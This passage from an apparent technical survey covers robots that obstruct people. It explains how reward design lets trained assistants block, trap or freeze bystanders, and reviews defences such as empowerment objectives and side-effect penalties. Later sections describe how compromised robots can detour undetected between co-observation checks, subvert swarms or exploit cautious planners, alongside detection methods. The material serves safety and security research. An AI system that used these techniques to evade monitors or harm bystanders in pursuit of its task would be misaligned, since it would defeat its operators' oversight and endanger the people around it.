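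## Robots whose task leads them to block bystanders

A delivery robot that waits in a storeroom doorway so it can start its next job sooner is working correctly, but its objective gives no weight to the people it blocks. Suppose it loses one point for every second it takes to start that job. Waiting in the nearest bay instead would delay the start by ten seconds, so the robot would lose 10 more points. Staying in the doorway would make a nurse who is about to arrive wait two minutes, but the robot loses no points for that delay, so it stays.

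If the designer also deducts w points for every second that someone else waits, choosing the doorway loses the robot 120w points, and the bay is the better choice once w exceeds about 0.08 (10/120). The robot would use the bay even if a second of the nurse's time counted for only a tenth as much as a second of its own. It is hard to notice before deployment that the score omits the nurse, and then to find a way to count what she loses.

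### Hide-and-seek players that barricaded doors

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) showed in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* that simulated agents can learn to block others without being directly rewarded for it. They trained the agents to play hide-and-seek in an arena with walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each time step, the hiders gained a point if all of them were out of sight and lost one if a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers received the opposite score. The seekers could not move for the first 96 of the 240 steps, and neither team scored during that time.

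The agents could also lock objects in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. After about 25 million games, the hiders were pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them to make shelters. They also learned to barricade doors.

The seekers took another 75 million games to learn to climb over the barriers with ramps. Within 10 million more, the hiders were locking the ramps at the edge of the arena before they built anything. After 380 million games in total, the seekers had learned to stand on a box and ride it to the shelter, although the researchers had expected the contest to end with the locked ramps. The hiders responded by locking every box first.

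These 2019 results come from a game, but they are a good reason to watch what robots do with movable objects during a trial, because the researchers could not have predicted from the reward alone that the agents would lock up the ramps.

Keeping the seekers out earned points because they were opponents. A robot might also learn to block someone it isn't competing against, such as a nurse at a storeroom door. It helps to measure what the nurse loses in order to see how this could happen.

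### Counting a person's options in bits

Empowerment is the mutual information between an agent's actions and its later states. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

Here A is the action, S′ is the state that follows, and H is uncertainty in bits. Suppose the nurse is standing where two corridors cross. She is equally likely to go in any of four directions, and each leads to a different cell of the floor. The uncertainty about where she will end up is 2 bits (log₂ 4) before she chooses and zero afterwards, so her empowerment is 2 bits. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gets the same figure for the middle cell of a small grid.

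If a robot with a long trolley parks across the crossing and her actions now lead to only two cells, equally likely, she has 1 bit left. If she cannot move at all, she has 0 bits. She would also have 0 bits in a crowd that carried her to one of the four cells at random whichever way she tried to walk, because knowing her action would not help an observer predict where she ended up.

*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) defines empowerment as the highest mutual information that any way of choosing actions could achieve. When every action has one certain result, this is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) calls this highest value "potential empowerment" and distinguishes it from "effective empowerment", the influence that a particular way of acting achieves.

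Designers of assistive robots like empowerment because a robot can increase it without knowing what a person wants. However, it counts the places a person can reach without weighting them by importance. If a patient can reach eight places and a robot blocks one, her empowerment falls only from 3 bits to 2.8, even if the blocked place is the only toilet. Ji and colleagues prove more generally that when some goals matter more than others, a state with high empowerment may give an agent no advantage in the tasks it will have to do.

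### Helping one person at another's expense

Earlier work on assistants that empower people mostly paired one robot with one person. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) added a second person whom the robot was not helping. They posted the study in November 2025 and later revised it under the title *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*.

The simulated floor is a grid with walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant that serves only the user. Each person scores by reaching a goal, and one person's success does not reduce the other's. Both people follow fixed route-planning rules, while the assistant learns with PPO, one of the algorithms Müller used for warehouse robots.

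In one layout from the first version, the user starts trapped in a corner and the bystander has to leave through a narrow hallway. The assistant learned to push a box, which gave the user more room but shut the bystander in. It could have helped the user just as much by moving aside without touching the box. It could also have pulled the box back afterwards, but it never did, because its reward depended only on the user's empowerment.

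Yang and colleagues add up the bystander's expected empowerment over a run, once with the trained assistant and once with a reference assistant. They define the bystander as disempowered if the total is lower with the trained assistant.

They then prove a theorem about when this happens. An action is a trade-off if it increases the user's empowerment and reduces the bystander's. Suppose the trained assistant makes η more trade-offs than the reference assistant, and each reduces the bystander's empowerment by at least δ bits over the rest of the run. Suppose also that its other differences in behavior restore at most ε bits in total. The bystander then loses at least ηδ − ε bits. For example, if the assistant makes four extra trade-offs of half a bit each and restores at most 1.5 bits, the bystander loses at least half a bit.

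Closing a chokepoint is a trade-off of this kind if it gives the user more options but leaves the bystander fewer places to reach. The theorem assumes that the assistant makes such trade-offs and mostly just adds up their consequences. Experiments are needed to find out whether training leads an assistant to make them.

### How often it happened, and how

For the revised study, Yang and colleagues generated 400 five-by-five grid layouts and trained each assistant on one of two objectives, neither of which took the bystander into account. Some assistants received a reward for the user's empowerment and no information about anyone's goal. Others received the user's goal and a reward for helping the user reach it.

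Some assistants had a body that took up a square, and they had to be next to a box to move it. They disempowered the bystander in 43% to 61% of layouts, depending on the condition. Other assistants had no body and could move any box from a distance, as a building's control system can operate doors and lifts. Their rate ranged from 27% to 96% across conditions.

The bystanders lost their options in several ways:

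- **Standing on the goal.** An embodied assistant stopped on the square that the bystander was trying to reach. This is the robot in the doorway again, with no broken part and no hostile operator.
- **Building a constriction.** The assistant moved boxes so that they narrowed or closed a passage. The blockage then stayed in place wherever the assistant went next.
- **Leaving someone trapped.** Freeing a person takes time, and an assistant gets nothing for it if that person's freedom isn't part of its reward.
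- **Freezing the bystander.** Some assistants could hold the bystander still for four steps. In the first version of the study, the assistant used this power more and more as training went on.

The freezing is the most surprising of these, because the reward has no term for the bystander. One likely reason is that a moving bystander reduces the user's empowerment by sometimes taking a square the user could have used and by making the results of the user's actions harder to predict. Holding the bystander still reduces both effects.

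### Why extra abilities did not always do more harm

The theorem suggests why an assistant with more power over the floor does not necessarily do more damage. The damage depends on how many trade-offs the assistant makes, and a new ability can add harmless ways to help the user as well as harmful ones.

An assistant that can move any box from a distance can remove the box trapping the user without driving through the bystander's corridor. It also has no body that could occupy anyone's goal. An assistant that can pull boxes as well as push them can undo a blockage. Freezing, however, gives the assistant a new way to harm the bystander.

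Limiting the assistant's abilities did not reliably protect the bystander either. In the first version's example layouts, an assistant that could only push boxes helped the user less than one that could also pull them, yet it disempowered the bystander to a similar degree. So a buyer can't assume that the simpler of two robots will be less obstructive.

### How far the results apply to real buildings

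The percentages come from small floors with a specially arranged starting layout, so they do not estimate how often a hospital robot would shut someone out. Yang and colleagues' layout generator kept only floors on which the user could start nearly enclosed, then put boxes around the user and placed the rest away from the bystander's path. The assistant therefore always began with a user to free and a bystander whose way was clear. A single box can also easily close a route on a floor of 25 squares, whereas the hospital corridor in the earlier examples has room for a person to walk past a robot.

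The study used a horizon of three steps, so it counted only where a person would be three moves later. If a square is a metre wide, the measure would miss a blocked door five metres along a corridor, even though the blockage could do a great deal of harm. The estimate also varies only the person's first move and then has everyone move at random. On an open floor with four possible moves, this gives about 0.62 bits, compared with 2 bits for the nurse at the crossing, because the two random moves weaken the link between the first move and where the person ends up.

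The simulated bystanders also behaved more rigidly than people do. They kept to their route-planning rules and could neither ask the robot to move nor shift a box themselves. The study probably exaggerates the problem for a nurse with free hands, but it is closer to the truth for a patient in a bed.

The result also depends on which assistant is used for comparison. Yang and colleagues compared the trained assistant with one that acted at random, which can itself get in the way or open a path by chance. The table uses invented figures for the bystander's average empowerment to show how this comparison can mislead.

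| No assistant | Random assistant | Trained assistant | Study's verdict | Compared with no assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 bits | 1.2 bits | 1.4 bits | No disempowerment | Bystander worse off |
| 1.3 bits | 1.6 bits | 1.4 bits | Disempowerment | Bystander better off |

Someone deciding whether to let a robot into a building needs the comparison with no robot, which *PopNavShift* used for pedestrian delays.

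The study is still good evidence for the narrower claim that an assistant can learn to obstruct a bystander even though nobody told it to and the two people's goals don't conflict. In another test, Yang and colleagues kept the walls, boxes and starting positions of one layout but moved the goals and the keys that each person had to collect first. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of 110 versions. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, and the assistant could not push the box to close the hallway. The layout seems to have mattered far more than what either person was trying to do.

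### Counting the bystander's empowerment as well

The simplest remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of these layouts and had no significant effect in the other 48%. The bystander's reward rose significantly, while the user's fell significantly. The revised study compares the original, new and random assistants in only one layout, where both people still did much better with the new assistant than with the random one.

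Whether it is acceptable for a robot to help its user less so that it doesn't block a bystander depends on who the user and bystander are. A hospital may accept a slower delivery for a porter if it lets a patient leave her room. A disabled person who buys an assistive robot for the home has a stronger claim to its full help, but probably not if that means trapping a carer in the kitchen.

Adding up bits can also count trapping a person as no worse than narrowing their options. A person loses 1 bit each time the number of places they can reach is halved, so someone who goes from two places to one, and is now trapped, loses the same amount as someone who goes from eight to four. An assistant that maximizes the sum would make either change if it gained the user slightly more than 1 bit. A site could avoid this by adding a firm rule that the robot must never reduce anyone's options below a set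 minimum.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes an objective for machines that deal with whole populations, based on a fair combination of many people's power over time. It builds on the approach in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). To apply any such objective on a busy floor, a robot needs to know what each bystander can do, a practical difficulty that Yang and colleagues raise about their own remedy. For example, it can calculate the options of a patient in a wheelchair correctly only if it knows that she can't use the steps.

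### Penalties that protect only the robot's own options

Researchers have also tried to prevent side effects, which are changes that a robot's task does not require, by penalizing the robot for them. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) breaks this penalty into a baseline state and a measure of how far the current state differs from it. It proposes measuring the difference as the average loss in the robot's ability to reach other states.

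*Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen et al., 2021) points out that several methods for avoiding side effects consider only the acting robot's future abilities. These methods would barely penalize a robot for parking in a storeroom doorway and keeping a nurse out, because the robot can drive away at any time and so loses none of its own options.

The baseline can also cause trouble. If the robot compares the floor with how it looked at the start, it may count a nurse's moving a cart as a side effect. The robot could then improve its score by moving the cart back.

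*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) instead proposes rewarding the robot for preserving its ability to do other tasks later, with a reward designed to avoid giving it a reason to interfere with changes made by others. But these are still tasks the robot itself would do. In the hospital corridor, a robot could leave a cart where no bed can get past, but the robot still can to make its future deliveries.

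Penalizing side effects can also make a robot worse at its job, and a robot that can't find its way out of an area is itself an obstruction. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a set of simulated puzzles in which agents create or remove patterns, the penalties almost always reduced performance. In one task, even fairly mild penalties almost completely stopped the agent from finding the exit, without making it any safer.

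### Preserving what other people need to do

Alamdari and colleagues address this by basing part of the robot's reward on how well others can do afterwards. They multiply each agent's expected future reward by a number they call a caring coefficient, which works like the weight w in the doorway example.

They tested this on a simulated floor where two agents each have to enter a factory, make a box and leave. The factory has only one key, so an agent that leaves with it shuts the other out as effectively as a robot parked in the entrance would. The table shows their results with both agents on the floor at the same time.

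| Weight on the second agent | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so returning it is worthwhile once the first agent's weight on the second agent's points exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. If the first agent lets the second go first, it loses 8 points and saves the second agent 8, so it does this only when the weight is above 1.

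A very small weight thus removed nearly all the harm. Yang and colleagues' joint objective weighted the bystander and the user equally, and a smaller weight on the bystander might have protected the bystander with less loss to the user. This would be worth testing, especially on floors where the robot can help one person without blocking another, as it could have in the hallway.

In a real building, listing other people's tasks may be easier than estimating their rewards. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, describe rewarding the robot for each task that others could still start once it has finished. A hospital might list "take a bed from the lift lobby to the ward" and "take a trolley to the storeroom". The assessor's map of routes and chokepoints already contains most of the information needed to write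 this list.

The basic version weights each task by how likely someone is to attempt it. If the total weight is worth 100 seconds of the robot's time and a trolley has a 20% chance of needing the corridor, the robot will accept a delay of up to 20 seconds to keep the corridor clear. For an emergency bed with a 0.1% chance of needing it, the robot will accept a delay of only 0.1 seconds. The designer should therefore also weight each task by how much it matters, which Alamdari and colleagues allow for in another version, or judge the robot by the worst case.

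Several of these formulas count effects on other people only when the robot finishes its job. A robot could therefore block a corridor for ten minutes and clear it just before finishing without being penalized. In some cases, it could even avoid the penalty by never finishing. The version used in the key experiment is a better choice for preventing obstruction because it counts effects on others at every step.

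Fleets that plan their routes centrally can instead learn where people usually walk and route the robots around them. Heuer, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Conflict Mitigation in Shared Environments using Flow-Aware Multi-Agent Path Finding*, using simulated pedestrians and recordings of real people's movements. The method reduced conflicts between robots and people by up to 55% without making the robots less efficient. Usual patterns don't predict rare events well, though, so a corridor that is empty on most nights may still need a rule that keeps it clear for emergency beds.

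A weight on other people's interests can also be negative. Alamdari and colleagues warn that someone could use their method to make a robot deliberately reduce other agents' wellbeing or options. With w set to −0.1 in the doorway example, the robot would gain 12 points for making the nurse wait two minutes, and it would choose the doorway even if the bay were closer.

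## Hostile robots that block, and how a team detects them

A team can catch a compromised robot by comparing its position with its assigned route, even though the robot passes an identity check. This comparison doesn't work for a robot that an attacker brings in from outside, because that robot has no assigned route, but the identity check catches it.

### Teams whose task is to get in the way

Ivanová and Surynek (2017) discuss two versions of blocking as a task in its own right in *Area Protection in Adversarial Path-Finding Scenarios with Multiple Mobile Agents on Graphs*. In one, adversarial cooperative path finding, which they had analysed in 2014, two teams compete to get their robots to their destinations. A robot cannot enter an occupied place or push the occupant out, so a team can slow its opponents by putting robots in their way.

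In area protection, only the attackers have destinations. Each one tries to reach its own target inside an area, and the defenders try to keep them out by occupying places on the way. The defenders know where all the targets are but not which one each attacker is heading for.

Ivanová and Surynek prove that area protection is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Researchers generally believe such problems are harder than the NP-hard route planning described earlier. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a map where an attacker gets through if a defender arrives one step late. A similar proof shows that adversarial cooperative path finding is also PSPACE-hard, and the only known upper limit for that problem is exponential running time.

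A simple blocking method often works well, so the difficulty of finding a perfect plan gives an operator little protection. Ivanová and Surynek's method simulates the attackers' shortest routes, finds the place that most of them use, and looks for a nearby gap between obstacles. It assigns enough defenders to fill the gap, treats the gap as closed, and repeats the search.

They compared this with sending each defender to a random target or to the nearest one. The table shows how many of 100 attackers reached their targets within 150 moves against only ten defenders, when the two teams started in separate areas. Each figure is an average of ten simulated runs.

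| Map | Random targets | Nearest targets | Gaps on busy routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building with rooms | 78.5 | 69.9 | 30.2 |
| Ruined building | 85.6 | 85.9 | 14.7 |
| Waterfront with bridges | 75.3 | 65.5 | 14.9 |
| Forest | 65.1 | 67.0 | 66.0 |

On three of the maps, ten defenders in the right gaps stopped most of the 100 attackers. This didn't work on the forest map, which had too many irregular openings. With 100 defenders on that map, 61.5 attackers got through when the defenders filled gaps, compared with 35.3 when they were given random targets. Ivanová and Surynek report no runs without defenders, so some attackers might have run out of moves even if nothing had blocked them.

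An assessor can use the same search to protect a building by simulating everyone's trips and checking which of the busiest gaps are also part of a minimum cut. Those gaps are good candidates for a camera or a second route.

### How many robots close a passage

Suppose robots of width r stand evenly spaced across a passage of width W, and the aim is to stop anything of width g or more. With n robots, there are n + 1 gaps, and each must be narrower than g. The number of robots therefore has to satisfy:

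n > (W − g)/(r + g)

For robots 0.7 metres wide, the smallest numbers are:

| Passage | To stop a 1 m bed | To stop a 0.7 m robot | To stop a 0.5 m person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m doorway | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.4 m corridor | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 m hall | 7 | 9 | 10 |

It takes fewer robots to cover a given width if each can act at a distance. In *Multi-Robot Dynamic Swarm Disablement*, Fogler and Agmon consider robots that protect crops from locusts by disabling any insect within range d. A line of k robots covers a width of 2dk, so four robots with a range of 1.5 metres could cover the 12-metre hall.

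In Fogler and Agmon's problem, the locusts fly straight ahead at a constant speed, and the faster robots try to minimize the total damage the locusts do before they are disabled or leave. Planning how best to send robots after individual locusts is NP-hard. Fogler and Agmon instead form the robots into a blocking line ahead of the swarm. If there are enough robots for a complete line, their algorithm finds the best place for a stationary line in time that grows with the cube of the number of robots plus the square of the number of locusts.

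In simulations, blocking lines prevented more damage than chasing once the swarm was large, and their effectiveness depended less on the robots' speed. A stationary line prevented more damage even though some locusts escaped. When there were too few robots to form a complete line, they moved sideways along it to intercept as many locusts as they could.

These results provide little evidence about blocking people in a hall, who would walk around the end of a line of robots. The robots also disabled the locusts, whereas a robot that obstructs only with its body has to leave no usable gap. But one compromised robot is enough to block a doorway.

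### Detours that leave no trace in the reports

A central controller usually checks a robot by comparing its reported position with its planned one. *Resilience of Multi-Robot Systems to Physical Masquerade Attacks* (Wardega, Tron and Li, 2019) showed that this gives little protection against a physical masquerade attack, in which a compromised robot enters a forbidden place while reporting that it is still on its route. *HoLA Robots* calls this a plan-deviation attack and extends the analysis to several compromised robots.

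Other robots can catch a robot that lies about its location if they see one another. Wardega and colleagues assumed that robots on neighbouring grid squares notice each other and report it truthfully. In their model, the attacker controls one robot completely and knows every robot's route. The attack succeeds if that robot reaches a forbidden location without missing an expected sighting or causing an unexpected one.

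Ordinary route plans were almost always vulnerable to undetectable detours. The researchers found such a detour in 89% to 98% of cases on open 8-by-8 grids with 3 to 11 robots, depending on the number of robots, and in 94% to 100% of cases on larger grids with obstacles. When robots moved continuously, 117 of 120 plans were vulnerable. Robots that could see further, or ceiling cameras, would presumably detect more detours.

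### Routes that make robots check on one another

Wardega and colleagues propose a defence that plans robots' routes together with co-observations, which are scheduled meetings where robots check that each is where the plan says it should be. The planner looks for routes on which any detour into a forbidden place would make the robot miss at least one co-observation. If it finds such routes, a single compromised robot cannot enter a forbidden place undetected, even if the attacker knows the whole plan.

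Finding such routes takes a lot of computing. The researchers tested 50 cases of each size and allowed two hours for the secure plan.

| Grid and number of robots | Ordinary plan already safe | Made safe | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5, 2 robots | 12 | 36 | 2 |
| 10 × 10, 2 robots | 6 | 20 | 24 |
| 10 × 10, 3 robots | 3 | 16 | 31 |
| 10 × 10, 5 robots | 5 | 11 | 34 |
| 15 × 15, 5 robots | 0 | 7 | 43 |

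The meetings also make the robots' journeys longer. Wardega and colleagues gave each secure plan five more time steps than the ordinary plan, but did not measure how much further the robots drove. Two robots with destinations in different rooms had to travel together for a long way.

Plans that kept robots close together were safer because the robots saw each other more often, but they also make it harder to keep corridors clear. Two robots driving side by side for security can block the 2.4-metre corridor, but people could get past if the robots drove a minute apart.

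### Telling robots less about the plan

*HoLA Robots* instead leaves the routes unchanged. The controller still collects the robots' sightings of one another, but it releases the plan in short pieces so that an attacker cannot tell which detours are safe.

Suppose an attacker has compromised robot A, which could enter a forbidden storeroom and return in four steps. If the attacker knows that robot B will spend those four steps at the far end of the corridor, A can make the detour without being seen. But if the controller has released only B's next step, B might turn the corner and see A. A stealthy attacker, defined as one who acts only when certain of escaping detection, will then keep A on its route.

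Before releasing a piece of the plan, the controller treats each robot in turn as compromised. It computes where the other robots might go after their released steps, and checks whether the compromised robot could take a forbidden detour and be certain that the others would not notice. If the controller cannot rule this out, it tries a shorter piece. *HoLA Robots* proves that a stealthy attacker will not deviate from any plan released in pieces that pass this check. The proof covers several compromised robots if they act independently and do not know which other robots are compromised.

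The check does not always succeed. In simulations with 10 to 100 robots on 32-by-32 grids, about 98% of scenarios passed when the controller released one step at a time, and about 90% passed when it released many. The share was lower for small fleets, falling to about 70% with ten robots, because robots seldom meet on an emptier floor.

There is also no guarantee against a bold attacker, which deviates without being certain it will succeed. The next table shows how often the controller missed a bold attacker's visit to a forbidden place.

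| Steps released at a time | Robots report only their own positions | Robots also report each other |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 16% |
| More than 25 | About 94% | About 64% |

Even the better figure of 16% is high for a place that must stay clear. When the controller released the longest pieces that passed its check, it missed 22% of bold attacks in a fleet of 100. Attackers succeeded less than 10% of the time when they went unseen for fewer than 15 steps at a stretch, but about 70% of the time when they went unseen for up to 40 steps.

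The robots drive no further than before, but the controller's check takes time. It took 48 seconds on average for ten robots and about two minutes for 100, and never more than six minutes. Releasing fewer steps can also slow the robots' work.

Short pieces also make a fleet more dependent on its network. If each step takes a second, a robot that has received its next 13 steps can keep driving through a ten-second network failure, while a robot that has received only one stops almost at once. An operator who shortens the pieces for security may therefore make fleet-wide stoppages more likely. An existing release scheme designed to cope with delays averages about 13 steps, and it missed about 37% of bold attacks in the same simulations.

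### How far a robot can stray between checks

Yang and Tron (2024), in *Enhancing Security in Multi-Robot Systems through Co-Observation Planning*, calculate where a robot could go between two checks. A robot with top speed v can travel at most vT between checks that are T seconds apart. It can therefore visit a place only if the distance from its position at the first check to that place, plus the distance from there to its position at the second check, is no more than vT. These places form an ellipse.

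Suppose a robot can drive at 1 metre per second and another robot checks it every 20 seconds. If both checks happen at the same spot, it can just reach a place 10 metres away and return in time. It cannot reach a place 11 metres away, because the return trip would take 22 seconds. If the checks are at different spots, the robot has less time to spare for a detour:

| Distance between the two checks | Furthest it can stray sideways from the midpoint |
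|---|---|
| 0 m | 10 m |
| 12 m | 8 m |
| 16 m | 6 m |
| 20 m | 0 m |

The last three figures come from √(10² − c²), where c is half the distance between the checks. Walls and turns reduce the robot's actual reach, so the calculation won't underestimate it if the speed is right. The operator should base the calculation on the highest speed the motors can produce, because an attacker who controls the robot may be able to remove a software speed limit. At 2 metres per second, the 10-metre limit becomes 20 metres.

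Yang and Tron call a plan secure if none of these ellipses overlaps a forbidden place. A compromised robot can still enter a forbidden place under such a plan, but doing so will make it miss its next check.

The ellipse also limits how long a hidden blockage can last. If a doorway is x metres from a spot where both checks happen, the robot can stand in it for at most T − 2x/v seconds without being detected. With T = 20 seconds and v = 1 metre per second, this is 8 seconds at 6 metres and 12 seconds at 4 metres. A nurse might repeatedly find a robot in the doorway without the controller detecting anything wrong, but each hidden blockage would be shorter than the 20 seconds between checks.

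This works only for places the robot has no reason to enter. A site can't permanently forbid the main corridor to robots that deliver along it. *HoLA Robots* allows forbidden places to change over time, so the site could forbid the corridor to each robot except during its scheduled crossing, although this would give the planner more constraints.

Yang and Tron tested their method on three robots exploring a 10-by-10-metre square with one obstacle and two forbidden zones. The planner could not find a secure plan until the researchers added a fixed checkpoint, such as a security camera. In the secure plan, the robots left one corner of the square unexplored.

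To restore the original routes, Yang and Tron added robots that only travel between routes and carry out checks. The three-robot task needed three extra robots, and the planner found no solution with two. Doubling a fleet for security would put many more robots in a hospital's corridors. The method for planning the extra robots' movements also does not yet include collision avoidance, so a site would need to check that they don't cause jams when they meet other robots.

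### Blocklists built from accusations

Some teams have no central controller to compare sightings with a plan. *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (2023) describes how the robots in such a team can agree on which members to ignore. "Byzantine" is the standard term for a team member that may behave in any way, including sending false information.

A robot that sees another misbehave sends out a signed accusation, and the other robots pass it on until everyone has it. A compromised robot can make false accusations, so the team can't ignore every accused robot. Each robot runs the same matching procedure, which selects as many accusations as possible with no robot appearing in more than one. The selected pairs of accuser and accused determine the blocklist, which lists the robots the team will ignore.

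The protocol assumes that honest robots accuse only dishonest ones, so every accusation involves at least one dishonest robot, either the accuser or the accused. Since no robot appears in two selected pairs, there can be no more pairs than dishonest robots. In a team of 20 with two dishonest robots, blocking every robot in the selected pairs would exclude at most four robots, two of them honest. A dishonest robot that accuses all its teammates can get only one of them excluded.

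*Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* shows that the honest robots eventually receive all the accusations and so agree on the blocklist. This requires a well-connected network, but how many connections it needs depends on how many robots are actually dishonest. An older method called W-MSR needs enough connections for the largest number of dishonest robots it might have to tolerate, even if every robot is honest.

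The routes need not get longer, but the team may lose honest robots. It could lose more of them in a hospital, where the assumption about accusations is less reliable. An honest robot that waits for a patient's bed to pass may miss its meeting. If another honest robot accuses it, the matching can pair the two and exclude both. The team should therefore require more evidence than one late arrival.

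### Outside robots that disrupt a swarm

Route plans and blocklists of team members do little to stop a robot that never joined the team. SwarmFlawFinder, a testing tool that Jung and colleagues published in 2022, searches for ways such a robot can disrupt a drone swarm. It adds an outside drone to a simulated mission, varies how that drone flies, and focuses on flights that change the swarm's decisions in new ways. In tests on four swarm algorithms, it found 42 previously unknown flaws, which the algorithms' developers confirmed.

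Drones in a group react to an outside drone as an obstacle. Li, He and colleagues used the same weakness to steer a single robot off course. Developers can add an uncooperative robot to their simulations and look for missions that fail when it gets close.

A hostile robot may also pose as a member of the team. *Exploiting Robotic Swarm Characteristics for Adversarial Subversion in Coverage Tasks* (Sanghvi, 2017) studies surveillance swarms whose robots are identical and anonymous. Such a swarm copes well when robots join or leave, but an attacker can add robots, called moles, that prevent it from detecting and repairing gaps in its coverage. Authentication would expose the moles, but it would require the swarm to give up some anonymity.

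### A robot that drives others away by keeping its distance

A robot can also take over a place by exploiting the rule its teammates use to spread out. Wenger, Eberhard and Ebel (2025), in *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems*, studied this in a swarm that monitors an area. Each robot is responsible for the points closer to it than to any other robot, and repeatedly moves to the centre of that region.

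Suppose three robots share a 12-metre corridor. They settle at 2, 6 and 10 metres, and each monitors a 4-metre stretch. The first robot's stretch includes a doorway at 3 metres. If the middle robot is hostile and moves to 4 metres, the first robot's region shrinks, so the first robot moves back to 1.33 metres. The hostile robot is now the closest to the doorway, so the others leave it to the hostile robot, which has not touched another robot or reported a false position.

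A compromised member can do this, and so can an outsider that the swarm has accepted. For anyone who relies on the swarm to watch the door, the result is similar to physical obstruction, although the first robot could still drive to the doorway if its rule required it.

Wenger and colleagues tested five kinds of hostile robot. One drove straight to its target. Another behaved normally at first, then moved towards it in small steps. Two blended normal movement with a pull towards the target, one more aggressively than the other. The fifth reported false positions until it arrived.

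Their detector is a neural network trained on normal robot behavior from 350 simulated missions, with no examples of attacks. For each move a robot makes, the network estimates how likely a normal robot would be to make the same move, given the shape of the area and the other robots' positions. The detector then averages the logarithms of these likelihoods over the mission and flags the robot if the average is too low.

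Averaging is necessary because normal robots sometimes make unusual movements. If 5% of normal movements looked unusual and the detector flagged a robot after just one, a normal robot would have about a 64% chance of being flagged within 20 movements (1 − 0.95²⁰). In simulation, the detector with averaging flagged at least 80% of each kind of hostile robot and fewer than 5% of normal robots.

The researchers also ran 206 missions with three to five real wheeled robots and got similar results, with slightly fewer detections. The robot that lied about its position was harder to catch in the small test area because the jump from its last false position to its true one was shorter. A hostile robot could also lower suspicion by behaving normally for a while after an odd start, and one that happened to begin near its target hardly had to do anything unusual.

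Even with a 5% false alarm rate, most alarms can be false when hostile robots are rare. Suppose a site has 50 normal robots for every hostile one, and the detector catches 80% of hostile robots. For every 0.8 correct alarms there would be 2.5 false ones, so only about a quarter of the alarms would be correct. If the site stops each flagged robot where it stands, most of the resulting blockages will involve normal robots. Sending the robot to a parking bay to be checked would obstruct fewer people, provided it still obeys commands.

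### Giving untrustworthy robots more room

Robots must also avoid collisions while the team is still working out which robots to trust. The control barrier function described earlier requires dh/dt ≥ −γh, where h measures how much room is left and γ controls how quickly a robot may use it up. In 2022, Hardik Parwana and colleagues proposed adjusting γ separately for each neighbour. A robot gives each neighbour a trust score based on whether that neighbour's movements make the constraint easier or harder to satisfy. It then raises γ for trusted neighbours and lowers it for others.

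Suppose two robots are 2 metres apart and the smallest safe distance is 1 metre, so h is 3. The constraint allows them to approach each other at a combined speed of 0.75γ metres per second. If the neighbour approaches at 0.5 metres per second, the robot may respond as follows:

| γ (per second) | Combined speed allowed | What the robot may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (trusted) | 0.75 m/s | Advance at up to 0.25 m/s |
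| 0.4 (distrusted) | 0.30 m/s | Must back away at 0.20 m/s or faster |

The adjustment lets cooperative robots pass closely and makes a robot respond earlier to another that might cause a crash. But a hostile robot can make a cautious one retreat just by driving at it. The cautious robot may have nowhere to go if it is in a corridor with a wall or a patient behind it.

If the hostile robot is parked in a doorway, the lower γ only makes other robots approach it more slowly, and they still end up waiting outside.

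### After the team has identified the robot

Suppose a team checks for missing robots every 20 seconds, and a compromised robot leaves its route immediately after a check and drives to a corridor 15 metres away. It arrives after 15 seconds, and the team notices its absence at the next check, 5 seconds later. If staff then take 12 minutes to reach the robot and move it, the corridor stays blocked for 12 minutes and 5 seconds. With checks every 10 seconds, the team would notice before the robot arrived, but the blockage would be only 10 seconds shorter.

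Most defences respond to a hostile robot by excluding it from the team. *Antagonistic Behavior in Networks of Systems*, from the University of Stuttgart, describes how the remaining robots in a surveillance swarm can then spread out to cover the whole area again. This can restore the swarm's view of a doorway, but it doesn't move a robot that is blocking the doorway.

Honest robots can't protect the doorway by occupying it first, as the defenders did in area protection, because they would then block it themselves. The controller can't rely on ordering the hostile robot to leave either, because the attacker decides whether it obeys. Staff learn from the alarm where to go and that they shouldn't trust the robot's own reports, but to reopen the doorway they need a way to move the robot without relying on its software.

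## Attacks that make honest robots stop in the way

An attacker can often block a corridor just by giving an honest robot a reason to stop there, without bringing in a hostile robot or taking control of one. If the robot stops whenever it is unsure, the attacker can stop it by making it unsure.

If a designer treats a collision as 100,000 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, the robot should stop whenever it estimates the chance of a collision at more than 1 in 100,000. This rule is reasonable when uncertainty arises by chance, because such cases are rare and usually brief. But an attacker can create uncertainty on purpose, choose where it occurs and keep it going, and only has to raise the estimated risk slightly to stop the robot.

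In a semantic denial-of-service attack, a harmless-looking situation makes a correctly running planner stop or give up its task. The freezing robot problem is a similar weakness that can occur without an attacker.

### Separating excessive caution from proper caution

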